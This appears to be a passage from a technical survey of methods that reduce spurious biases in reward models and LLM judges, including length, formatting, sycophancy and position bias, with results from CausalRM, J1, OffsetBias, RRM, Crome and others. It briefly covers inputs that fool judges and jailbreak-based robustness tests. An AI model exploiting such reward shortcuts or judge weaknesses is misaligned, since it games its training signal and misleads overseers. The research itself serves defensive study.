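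The adversary is trained to predict the preference label from the non-causal code, so the encoder learns to remove anything that predicts preferences from that code. In the 80% example, length predicts preferences, so the adversary pushes length out of the non-causal code, where it belongs, and the reconstruction term encourages the encoder to store it in the causal code instead. An adversary trained to predict length from the causal code would avoid this problem, but it would need a measurement of length, and CausalRM is meant to work without named features.

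The paper proves that a method of this general kind can recover the true causal factors, up to an invertible transformation. However, the proof assumes that there are several environments, that the spurious features behave differently across them, and that the causal code has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM trains on one preference dataset at a time, and its loss does not compare environments.

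Its test results are still good. In one test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Anthropic's test data | Average accuracy on four other datasets |
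|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN, aimed at the phrase | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty, aimed at the phrase | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On Anthropic's data, adding the phrase to test responses lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. If the researchers added the phrase to each response independently, a model that always chose the response with the phrase when only one had it, and otherwise kept its normal accuracy, would score about 62%. The ordinary model scored slightly lower, so it must have relied very heavily on the phrase.

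On correct mathematical solutions, CausalRM's score had a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD penalty. A constant score would vary even less, but CausalRM's score did respond to content, falling in 86.1% of cases when a wrong final answer replaced the correct one.

It is less clear why the method works. A bottleneck should keep a phrase that identifies the chosen response 94% of the time. Removing the adversary raised the deviation across length bins to 0.13, so the adversary seems to have reduced the dependence on length in practice, despite the theoretical concern. The researchers also report results for a version with a single code, but its accuracies match InfoRM's in every column, so it probably used InfoRM's much stronger bottleneck. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having two codes.

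PPO with CausalRM raised accuracy on the two main sets of mathematics problems from 66.9% to 74.0%, while PPO with the ordinary reward model reached 67.8%. GoalRM, which trains the representation by contrasting good and bad responses but doesn't split it into causal and non-causal codes, reached 72.5%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model therefore didn't require the split.

### Deleting one direction after training

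All these methods require training the reward model again. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead edited five finished reward models. To find a direction for length, they compared the hidden states of long and short answers to the same questions:

p = average h for long answers − average h for short answers, rescaled to length 1.

They then removed each hidden state's component along p:

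h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the score is w · h, where w holds the weights of the linear layer, the edit has the same effect as replacing w with w − (w · p) p. The edit needs no change to the rest of the network, but it also removes any other information that lies along p. If w points in the direction of quality, and the cosine between that direction and p is 0.6, deleting p reduces the score's response to quality by 36%.

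To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model lengthen correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one of ordinary length. Four recent models did worse when the correct solution was long, so they had a bias against length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, deleting the direction raised accuracy with long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy with short ones stayed at about 81%.

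An older model based on DeBERTa preferred long solutions. It picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was long, but only 49.5% when it was short. After the edit, both figures were about 46%. The edit removed the length shortcut, but without it the model had little ability to judge mathematics.

A similar edit nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, the change for each model ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain. The hedging edit didn't change average accuracy on RewardBench 2, while the length edit lowered it from 70.1% to 69.3%.

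The length edit also made best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems depend less on length, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

Deleting one direction can also leave information behind. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize long answers, deleted the direction it used, and trained a second one. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random long answer above a random short one (0.5 is guessing). AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the second classifier could still detect length.

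### Good and bad agreement share a direction

The same technique worked badly for sycophancy. The researchers found a direction that separated answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from those that disagreed. They deleted this direction and tested the models on multiple-choice math questions from GSM8K-MC. The table shows how often a model accepted a wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without one, and how often it accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had answered incorrectly without one.

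| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| DeBERTa | 86.9% → 78.5% | 61.1% → 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 35.3% → 26.9% |

Four models accepted wrong suggestions less often, though for three of them the improvement was modest. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted them more often on these questions but less often on the three other question sets. All five models almost stopped benefiting from correct suggestions, which they accepted only 25% to 29% of the time, close to the rate of guessing among four options.

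The direction represents agreement in general, which is good when the user is right. Linear classifiers also had trouble distinguishing agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. To remove only the harmful agreement, an edit would also have to account for whether the claim is true, and a single fixed direction can't do that.

### Switching off formatting features

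*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits the early layers of reward models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state as a combination of a few dozen features from a large dictionary, and can convert that combination back. The method needed no new training because other researchers had already trained suitable autoencoders on the underlying language models.

The researchers generated 500 pairs of responses with the same text, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version, such as one that activated on the asterisks that mark bold type. They selected ten features from the first ten layers, set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response, and passed the reconstructed hidden states to the next layer.

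The edit raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the incorrect response has the richer style, by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points, a trade-off similar to the one with patterning. Normal accuracy, where the styles match, fell by about 1 point, which suggests the edit did little damage to the models' ability to judge content.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, because a simpler edit without them lowered overall accuracy from around 70% to between 48% and 60%. That drop may instead be due to how and where they applied the simpler edit. They subtracted the same vector, the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states, from every response, formatted or not, at several early layers. Later layers then had to process unfamiliar hidden states. Fein and colleagues removed only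 the component along one direction, and only from the final hidden state, with little loss of accuracy.

Reusing an edit on another reward model is risky even when both models come from the same base model. When the researchers took the features they found in a Skywork model and switched them off in Tulu, another model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Differences in formatting can't explain the drop in Normal accuracy, so the edit must also have disrupted Tulu's judgment of content.

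## Training generative judges on swapped and perturbed inputs

A reward model with a linear layer usually scores each response separately, so it can't favor a response for coming first or second. A generative judge is given instructions and usually two responses at once, and it writes a verdict, often with reasons. The order of the responses, the presence of a reference answer and the wording of the instructions can all bias the verdict. Developers use these verdicts as rewards or to label preference pairs.

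The order of the answers strongly affects untrained judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Random guessing would be inconsistent half the time, so the Llama model must often have chosen by position. Wording also affects verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that 25 judges were less consistent when the request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged. Consistency fell by 0.181 on a task with ordered grades and by at most 0.057 on three other tasks.

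Requiring a judge to write out its reasons doesn't necessarily reduce position bias, because the judge can favor the first answer and then find criteria that justify the choice. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant training method rewards only a correct final verdict, so a bad argument for the right answer gets the same reward as a good one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias in pairwise judging when the judge didn't reason before its verdict, but also some signs that reasoning first reduces bias in harder settings.

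### One judgment, three augmentations

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained judges to imitate GPT-4. They collected 105,000 questions, each with a pair of answers. GPT-4 scored each pair and gave its reasons, once with a reference answer and once without.

In one example, the question is how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two, would have produced if it had made two more. The first answer is "4", and the second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The target judgment is a score of 10 for the first answer and 1 for the second, with an explanation that the second is incomplete.

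In swap augmentation, the developer exchanges the two answers, their scores and the assistant names in the explanation. For example, if the second answer breaks off and the original scores are 10 and 1, the swapped version puts the broken-off answer first, with target scores of 1 and 10 and an explanation that criticizes Assistant 1. Without the name change, the explanation would contradict the scores.

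Reference support adds a correct answer to the input, in this case a total of four albums. GPT-4 then judges the pair again, and its new judgment becomes the target. The second judgment is needed because GPT-4's scores changed for most examples when it had a reference.

In reference drop, the developer instead removes the reference from a random selection of examples that have one, and uses the judgment GPT-4 wrote without it as the training target. This makes little difference for the album question, which contains all the necessary information. But if the reference supplied an obscure date, keeping the judgment written with the reference would train the judge to assert facts it could not check.

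The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reached the same verdict in both orders.

| Training | Test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No references | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| No references, with swaps | No references | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| No references | References | 73.1% | 67.8% |
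| References | References | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| References | No references | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Reference drop | No references | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Reference drop | References | 80.4% | 81.2% |

Swapping made the judge more consistent but barely changed how often it agreed with GPT-4. References helped a judge only if it had trained with them, and reference drop produced one judge that worked with or without references. Writing the explanation before the scores raised consistency only from 73.5% to 74.4%. It mainly made the remaining inconsistent verdicts more evenly split between favoring the first position and favoring the second.

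On tests without references, judges trained on 100,000 examples with all three augmentations were 1.0 to 3.4 points more consistent than judges of the same size trained without them, but agreed with GPT-4 1.0 to 2.6 points less often. Some of that lost agreement may be harmless, because GPT-4 was consistent on only 85.8% of pairs.

JudgeLM also agreed with people much less than it agreed with GPT-4. Its largest version, with 33 billion parameters, matched human labels on 75.2% of PandaLM, a separate test set. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reached 76.8% on the same test set with an 8-billion-parameter judge, up from 69.6% before training. On this test, smaller judges have therefore caught up with the best judge of 2023 but are only slightly better.

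### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

Swap augmentation treats the two orders of a pair of answers as separate examples. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the reward depend on both orders. They trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which the better answer was known. In one version, the judge received a reward of 1 if it chose the better answer in both orders and 0 otherwise.

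This rule removes any reward for always choosing the first answer, but it also strengthens the incentive to use other shortcuts. Suppose the judge can't identify the better answer in some hard pairs, and the longer answer is better in 60% of them.

| Strategy on the hard pairs | Average reward per verdict, ordinary rule | Average reward per pair, both-orders rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
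| Guess separately each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The advantage of choosing by length over guessing grows from 0.10 to 0.35. A judge can also choose by any other feature that stays with an answer when its position changes, such as formatting or tone.

The next table shows how the 8-billion-parameter J1 judges did on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of responses to problems with checkable answers. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Whitehouse and colleagues report for each order of the two responses.

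| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

(The paper's own count of verdicts that flipped is slightly lower for the third row, 36.8%, and almost the same for the last, 28.7%.)

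The both-orders reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8. Average accuracy in a single order barely changed, from 58.8% to 58.3%. The results were slightly better on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, where the share right in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4% and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

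Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores one response at a time and so can't have a position bias. On PPE Correctness it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, tied 9.4% and got 36.8% wrong. They conclude that it outperforms the pairwise judge on the stricter measure, which counts a pairwise verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. But breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judges' accuracy.

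### Comparing the two orders during training

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, kept a separate reward for each verdict and changed how GRPO compares the rewards. For each pair, the judge writes 16 judgments in one order and 16 in the other. The advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages a judgment, is the sum of two terms:

(reward − mean over all 32) / (standard deviation over all 32) + (reward − mean for this order) / (standard deviation for this order).

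Suppose a judge that favors the first answer is right in all 16 judgments when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Compared only with other judgments in the second order, a wrong verdict has an advantage of −0.58 and a correct one has +1.73. Adding a joint term that compares judgments across both orders changes these to −1.87 and +2.51, so training discourages the position-driven mistake much more strongly. Each order still needs its own term, because training with only the joint term hardly improved the judge.

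The researchers trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Its results on JudgeBench, converted to numbers of pairs, were as follows.

| | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 172 | 109 | 69 |
| After training | 199 | 66 | 85 |

The judge's consistency rose from 68.9% to 81.1%, and its accuracy in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%. It became consistent on a net 43 more pairs, of which it judged 27 correctly and 16 incorrectly. That is better than chance, but average accuracy in a single order rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. Ordinary GRPO on both orders, with twice the training time, did worse, raising consistency to 77.7% while average accuracy fell to 62.9%.

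Training on reasoning problems also made this judge worse at evaluating chat. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions. A judge trained the same way from a weaker general model improved on both tests.

Xu and colleagues treat inconsistency as evidence that a judge is guessing, which is often reasonable. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is right, since one that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. A gain in consistency should therefore be judged by how many of the newly consistent verdicts are right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a more favorable example, from two judges of moral arguments, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 31 billion. The smaller judge left 33.5% of pairs unresolved and matched the human choice on 78.5% of the rest. The larger one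 left 10.7% unresolved and matched the human choice on 80.4% of the rest. As a share of all pairs, correct verdicts were about 20 points higher for the larger judge, and incorrect verdicts only 3 points higher. Unlike the both-orders reward in J1, the larger model seems to have improved judgment as well as consistency.

### Wrong answers that look better

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length, so it doesn't address a judge's bias toward longer answers. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains judges on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

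They first tried asking GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but the results were rarely of the right difficulty. Asking for particular errors worked better, and they used two methods:

- For an off-topic answer, GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction with a different meaning and answered that one. The good answer came from a weaker model or an existing dataset and followed the original instruction.
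- For an erroneous answer, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing response with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. The good answer came from an existing dataset.

The researchers discarded failed generations and pairs that two existing judges both got right, which removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge on these and 268,000 ordinary preference examples. They also trained a reward model on the new pairs and some of the original data, then averaged its weights with those of the original model to produce a corrected reward model.

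The table shows accuracy on 80 handmade test cases covering six biases. The arrows compare each model without and with the OffsetBias pairs.

| What a biased judge prefers | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Length: the longer answer | 76.5% → 85.3% | 41.2% → 82.4% |
| Concreteness: citations, numbers and technical terms | 92.9% → 100% | 100% → 92.9% |
| Empty reference: an invented response when the user forgot to include a text | 34.6% → 92.3% | 53.8% → 46.2% |
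| Content continuation: continuing the input text instead of doing the task | 83.3% → 95.8% | 91.7% → 100% |
| Nested instruction: answering a question inside the input text | 29.2% → 50.0% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Familiar knowledge: a well-known fact or idiom instead of what the user asked for | 75.0% → 83.3% | 91.7% → 58.3% |
| All cases | 66.3% → 85.0% | 71.3% → 77.5% |

Both judges were trained with swap augmentation, so the 66.3% shows how much bias can remain after swapping. Training on ordinary preference data made two problems worse. Before judge training, the Llama model had scored 61.5% on empty references and 41.7% on nested instructions.

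The new pairs also made the judge more consistent. Across three general tests, it gave the same verdict in both orders 89.0% of the time, up from 79.5%. Removing swap augmentation from the full training mix lowered consistency by 3.4 points on one test and raised it by 3.2 on another. A judge that can identify the better answer probably relies less on position.

The reward model's results are harder to interpret because the test is so small. Overall, the model got five more of the 80 cases right, but on familiar knowledge it fell from 11 correct out of 12 to 7. On RewardBench, its average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, mostly because it improved on difficult chat prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.

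These are opposed pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, with the same risk of overcorrection. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers, so the models may have learned to penalize its style. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend the data only as a supplement because it could introduce the opposite biases.

### Style biases that remain

Swap augmentation, reference drop and both-orders rewards have almost no effect on style biases, because the better answer keeps its style in every version. Reference support can expose factual errors, but it does not train the judge to ignore formatting when both answers are correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that superficial inputs could make judges accept a response as correct even when they had a reference answer. Training on augmented data substantially reduced the problem, but prompting the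 judges to reason first did not reliably help.

Recent training methods directly change the style of training examples. Yang and colleagues used DPO to train their judge on examples that varied in order, length, format and reasoning style. Leaving out this stage lowered agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points on three tests, though agreement does not measure how much each bias changed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added biased features to rejected answers and trained generative judges on them with reinforcement learning. They report that this reduced bias and largely preserved general ability.

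Zhou and colleagues' benchmark covers 12 biases and counts a changed verdict as bias only if the judge was right before the change. This separates bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, whereas one that accepts "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" only because of the confident wording is biased. They argue that, by this standard, familiar knowledge bias is a kind of error.

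Current judges still have strong style biases. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every generative judge tested, including Claude Opus with reasoning. Tone sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept its verdict on only 9% of the items in a checked set with angry rewrites. The paper attributes this to bias, although a user might reasonably prefer the calmer of two equally accurate answers.

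A developer could show the judge each of the four comparisons from the crossed pairs described earlier in both orders, making eight inputs. If the reward required all eight verdicts to be right, a judge that always chose the longer answer would get none, because it would fail whenever the wrong answer was longer. A judge would rarely earn this reward early in training, so Xu and colleagues' joint comparison is a more practical starting point. Their formula allows any change that preserves the substance of the input, but they trained their judge only on changes of order.

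## Training against biases nobody has named

Most of the corrections described so far need somebody to name the bias first. A developer who removes the reward bonuses for length and bullet points can still miss one for a stock phrase or, as happened at OpenAI, for mentioning goblins. RRM and a later method called Crome instead specify what the reward should depend on, so developers don't have to name the biases.

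### Responses to somebody else's prompt

In RRM's causal graph, an artifact is anything about two responses that doesn't depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues derive two conditions that hold if artifacts have no effect on the preference label:

1. Once both responses are fixed, knowing the artifact doesn't help to predict the label.
2. Among pairs with the same quality signal, knowing the artifact doesn't help to predict the label.

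Each condition suggests a way to build new pairs from existing responses. For condition 1, the developer keeps two responses and changes the prompt, so the label can change while the artifact stays the same. For condition 2, the developer keeps an on-topic winner and replaces the loser, which changes the artifact but not the label.

In practice, the developer shuffles the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. Each prompt then has six responses, two of its own and four from other prompts. The original pair keeps its label, and the other 14 pairs follow two rules:

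- An on-topic response beats an off-topic one (eight pairs).
- Two off-topic responses tie (six pairs).

For example, when the prompt is the router question, even the wrong answer about unplugging the router ranks above a neatly bulleted bread recipe. The recipe and a long paragraph about taxes rank equally.

Nobody has to list the artifacts, because across the dataset each response wins four of the pairs that compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and loses four. Any feature that depends only on the response is therefore equally common among the winners and the losers in these pairs.

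Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary pairwise model on 700,000 preference pairs. They then ran it on a random half of the added pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples in all, so the filter kept about 35% of the pairs it examined. It kept a tie only if the model gave one response at least a 70% chance of winning, or a score gap of at least 0.85. The filter therefore discards ties where one response gets a score bonus of only 0.2, although a bonus that small can change a policy considerably.

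Some of the labels are also wrong. "I can't help with that" is a good answer to almost any dangerous request, but RRM would label a harmful on-topic answer as better than a refusal written for another prompt. If the ordinary model correctly prefers the refusal, the filter counts that as an error and keeps the pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe responses can win against or tie with safe ones, and suggest screening the pairs with a separate safety model.

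### A length bonus that satisfies every added pair

Liu and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that training on the original and added pairs removes the arrow from the artifact to the label. Their proof is that if the arrow existed, the two conditions would fail, which would contradict the labels on the added pairs.

A simple counterexample shows what this argument leaves out. Suppose a reward model computes

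score = relevance × (quality + length bonus),

where relevance is 1 for an on-topic response and 0 for an off-topic one.

| Response to the router question | Relevance | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, long | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bread recipe, short | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread recipe, long | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The model scores both router answers above both recipes and scores the recipes equally, so it gets every added pair right. But it still scores the long wrong answer above the short correct one. The added pairs don't discourage the length bonus, because a higher score for a long on-topic answer lowers the loss when that answer is paired with a recipe.

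Condition 1 can't rule out this model. Two fixed responses have fixed lengths, so the condition holds automatically, even if raters strongly prefer long answers. Condition 2 could rule it out only if it were enforced at every level of quality, and the ties enforce it only where neither response addresses the prompt. The proposition must therefore also assume that an artifact has the same effect whether or not the responses address the prompt. If the score were quality plus a length bonus, for example, the ties would push the bonus toward zero. However, the original pairs also stay in the training data, along with any preference for length in their labels.

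Training may weaken a single length detector more easily than it makes the detector depend on relevance. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen training responses, then used each reward model for best-of-N selection. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, even though all the candidates were on topic. But this is an easy case because the phrase is the same wherever it appears. *A Long Way to Go* had already tried pairs of on-topic and off-topic responses in 2023, which reduced the correlation with length but did not remove it.

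A developer can test for the problem by padding some responses and measuring how much their scores change, both with the prompts they were written for and with unrelated prompts. If padding raises the scores only with the original prompts, the reward model still favors longer responses and has only learned not to do so when the prompt is unrelated.

### What RRM gained on RewardBench

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM |
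|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Both models started from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Most of the improvement is in Chat Hard, which includes many wrong answers that respond to a slightly different instruction. Training a model to check relevance should help it reject those answers, whether or not the training removes any bias.

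Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning got worse because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, but that would explain a lack of improvement, not a loss of four points. A more likely cause is that about 70% of the training examples now contained an off-topic response. Wrong solutions to mathematics problems are still on topic, so these examples give the model little practice at detecting them. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score rose by only 1.2 points and the reasoning score fell again.

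The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the pairing rules from the effect of more and harder data. RRM trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary model, and the added ones had been filtered for difficulty. A fairer comparison would add an equal number of difficult on-topic pairs to the ordinary model's training data. Removing the ties only slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with DPO, from 52.5% to 51.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the pairs with a winner.

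### Naming the qualities instead of the biases

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed Crome to teach reward models finer distinctions than relevance. A capable language model, which they call the oracle, prepares the training data.

1. The oracle names five qualities that matter for the prompt. For a request for a table showing two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
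2. It rewrites the chosen response to make one quality worse, and the rejected response to make one quality better, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. To lower accuracy, for example, it wrote that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter.
3. The oracle checks each rewrite. In this example, it rejected the version that was supposed to be more concise.
4. The better version wins each of these edited pairs.
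5. The developer also puts pairs of answers to one question under an unrelated question and labels them ties. Two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play, for instance, tie under a question about serial-port standards.

The ties include edited pairs, because a rewrite that adds clarity often adds length as well. The loss is

preference loss on the original and edited pairs + λ × tie loss,

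with λ = 1 in the experiments. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward the model for large gaps between tied responses. Its stated aim requires a plus.) The researchers started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. After applying the same 0.2 filter as RRM, they had about 3.5 times the original amount of data.

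Crome doesn't need a list of biases, but it relies on the oracle to distinguish quality from style. In the global warming example, the oracle counted format as part of quality, which is reasonable because the user asked for a table. If the oracle also counted bullets as part of quality on prompts where they don't help, Crome would train the reward model to prefer them.

The ties have the same weakness as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the answer is relevant, which is what the counterexample does.

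### A theorem about perfect edits

In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical reason why edited pairs might help with unnamed biases. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- Every quality and every spurious feature is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on the qualities, through a quadratic formula with few nonzero coefficients.
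- The learned reward is also quadratic but may include spurious features.
- Qualities don't cause spurious features.
- Each edit flips exactly one quality and changes nothing that doesn't follow from it.

The researchers then fit the coefficients with a lasso, a regression that limits their total size and so favors solutions with many zeros. The error in the coefficients is roughly proportional to

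T × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where k is the number of qualities, ℓ the number of spurious features and m the number of edited examples. T is the total size of the true coefficients apart from the largest few, so it is zero if the true reward is simple enough. Suppose k = 5 and m = 10,000. Increasing the number of spurious features from 100 to 10,000 raises the square root only from 0.022 to 0.030. Many unnamed biases are then hardly harder to handle than a few.

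However, the theorem's assumptions leave out most of the practical difficulty. If an edit leaves length unchanged, a simple length bonus cancels out when the model compares the two versions. The edited pairs therefore can't reveal the bonus, and a penalty on large coefficients, such as the lasso's, is needed to set it to zero. The actual reward models are neural networks trained without a lasso, and their training data includes the original pairs, where length may predict the label. The theorem also assumes that improving a quality never changes a spurious feature, but Crome uses ties on edited pairs because such changes happen. The 2026 version lists formal guarantees of invariance as future work.

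### Where Crome did better and worse

All the models in the next table are pairwise, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and trained on UltraFeedback with or without added pairs. The figures are averages of three training runs.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
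| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

RRM's effects on safety and reasoning are the reverse of those Liu and colleagues found, so they seem to depend on the training data.

Crome's average score was higher than RRM's for all three base models, in both the pairwise and the Bradley–Terry form, but it did worse in some categories. With Gemma in the Bradley–Terry form, Crome scored 65.8% on Chat Hard and RRM scored 69.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome scored lower than RRM on both chat categories in both forms. On RewardBench 2, it was 5.6 points behind on precise instruction following and 4.4 behind on mathematics, but more than 9 points ahead on both factuality and safety.

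Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which tests reward models on altered versions of RewardBench's examples. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 alterations, and its average advantage across all 23 was 9.1 points. Much of that advantage came from three of the four alterations that add a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get a model to accept a harmful request), where Crome gained 51, 50 and 28 points over RRM. Without the four jailbreak alterations, the average advantage was 4.2 points. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM when the alteration appended other code to a solution.

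Most of Crome's advantage on altered examples comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered ones. Relative to their accuracy on RewardBench, Crome lost 19.8% on reWordBench, RRM lost 21.5%, and the ordinary model lost 21.8%.

### How much the ties contributed

The researchers trained versions of Crome with different ties. The table shows percentage-point differences from RRM.

| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | reWordBench |
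|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Edited pairs and ties under unrelated prompts | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| Edited pairs and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +9.9 |
| Edited pairs and matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +12.5 |
| Edited pairs, unrelated-prompt ties and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +11.3 |

For a matched-content tie, the oracle rewrites the rejected response so that it matches the chosen response in content but keeps its own style. Both responses stay on topic, so these ties can teach the reward model things that ties under unrelated prompts can't. They gave the best result on reWordBench, though Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewrites often didn't match the content exactly.

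The paper says that every version with ties outperformed the one without, but on RewardBench only two of the four did. Ties under unrelated prompts helped mainly on Chat Hard. The large gain in safety appeared even without ties, so it must come from the edited pairs.

### More data, or a better teacher

Srivastava and colleagues did more than Liu and colleagues to rule out the amount of data as an explanation. They gave RRM 25% or 50% more pairs of the same kind, but its average stayed at about 82.6%, which did not close the gap with Crome. Crome still scored about 86% after they cut its training data by a fifth or a third.

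But Crome also learns from Gemini's judgment of what makes an answer better, which RRM doesn't. Gemini scored 86.3% on RewardBench's safety category when used directly as a judge, almost the same as Crome's score. When the models were trained on 20,000 prompts from Skywork instead of UltraFeedback, the ordinary model scored much higher on safety, and Crome's safety advantage over RRM shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, replaced Gemini as the oracle, Crome's overall advantage on UltraFeedback was about half as large. The safety gain seems to come more from Gemini supplying information that UltraFeedback lacks than from removing a spurious feature.

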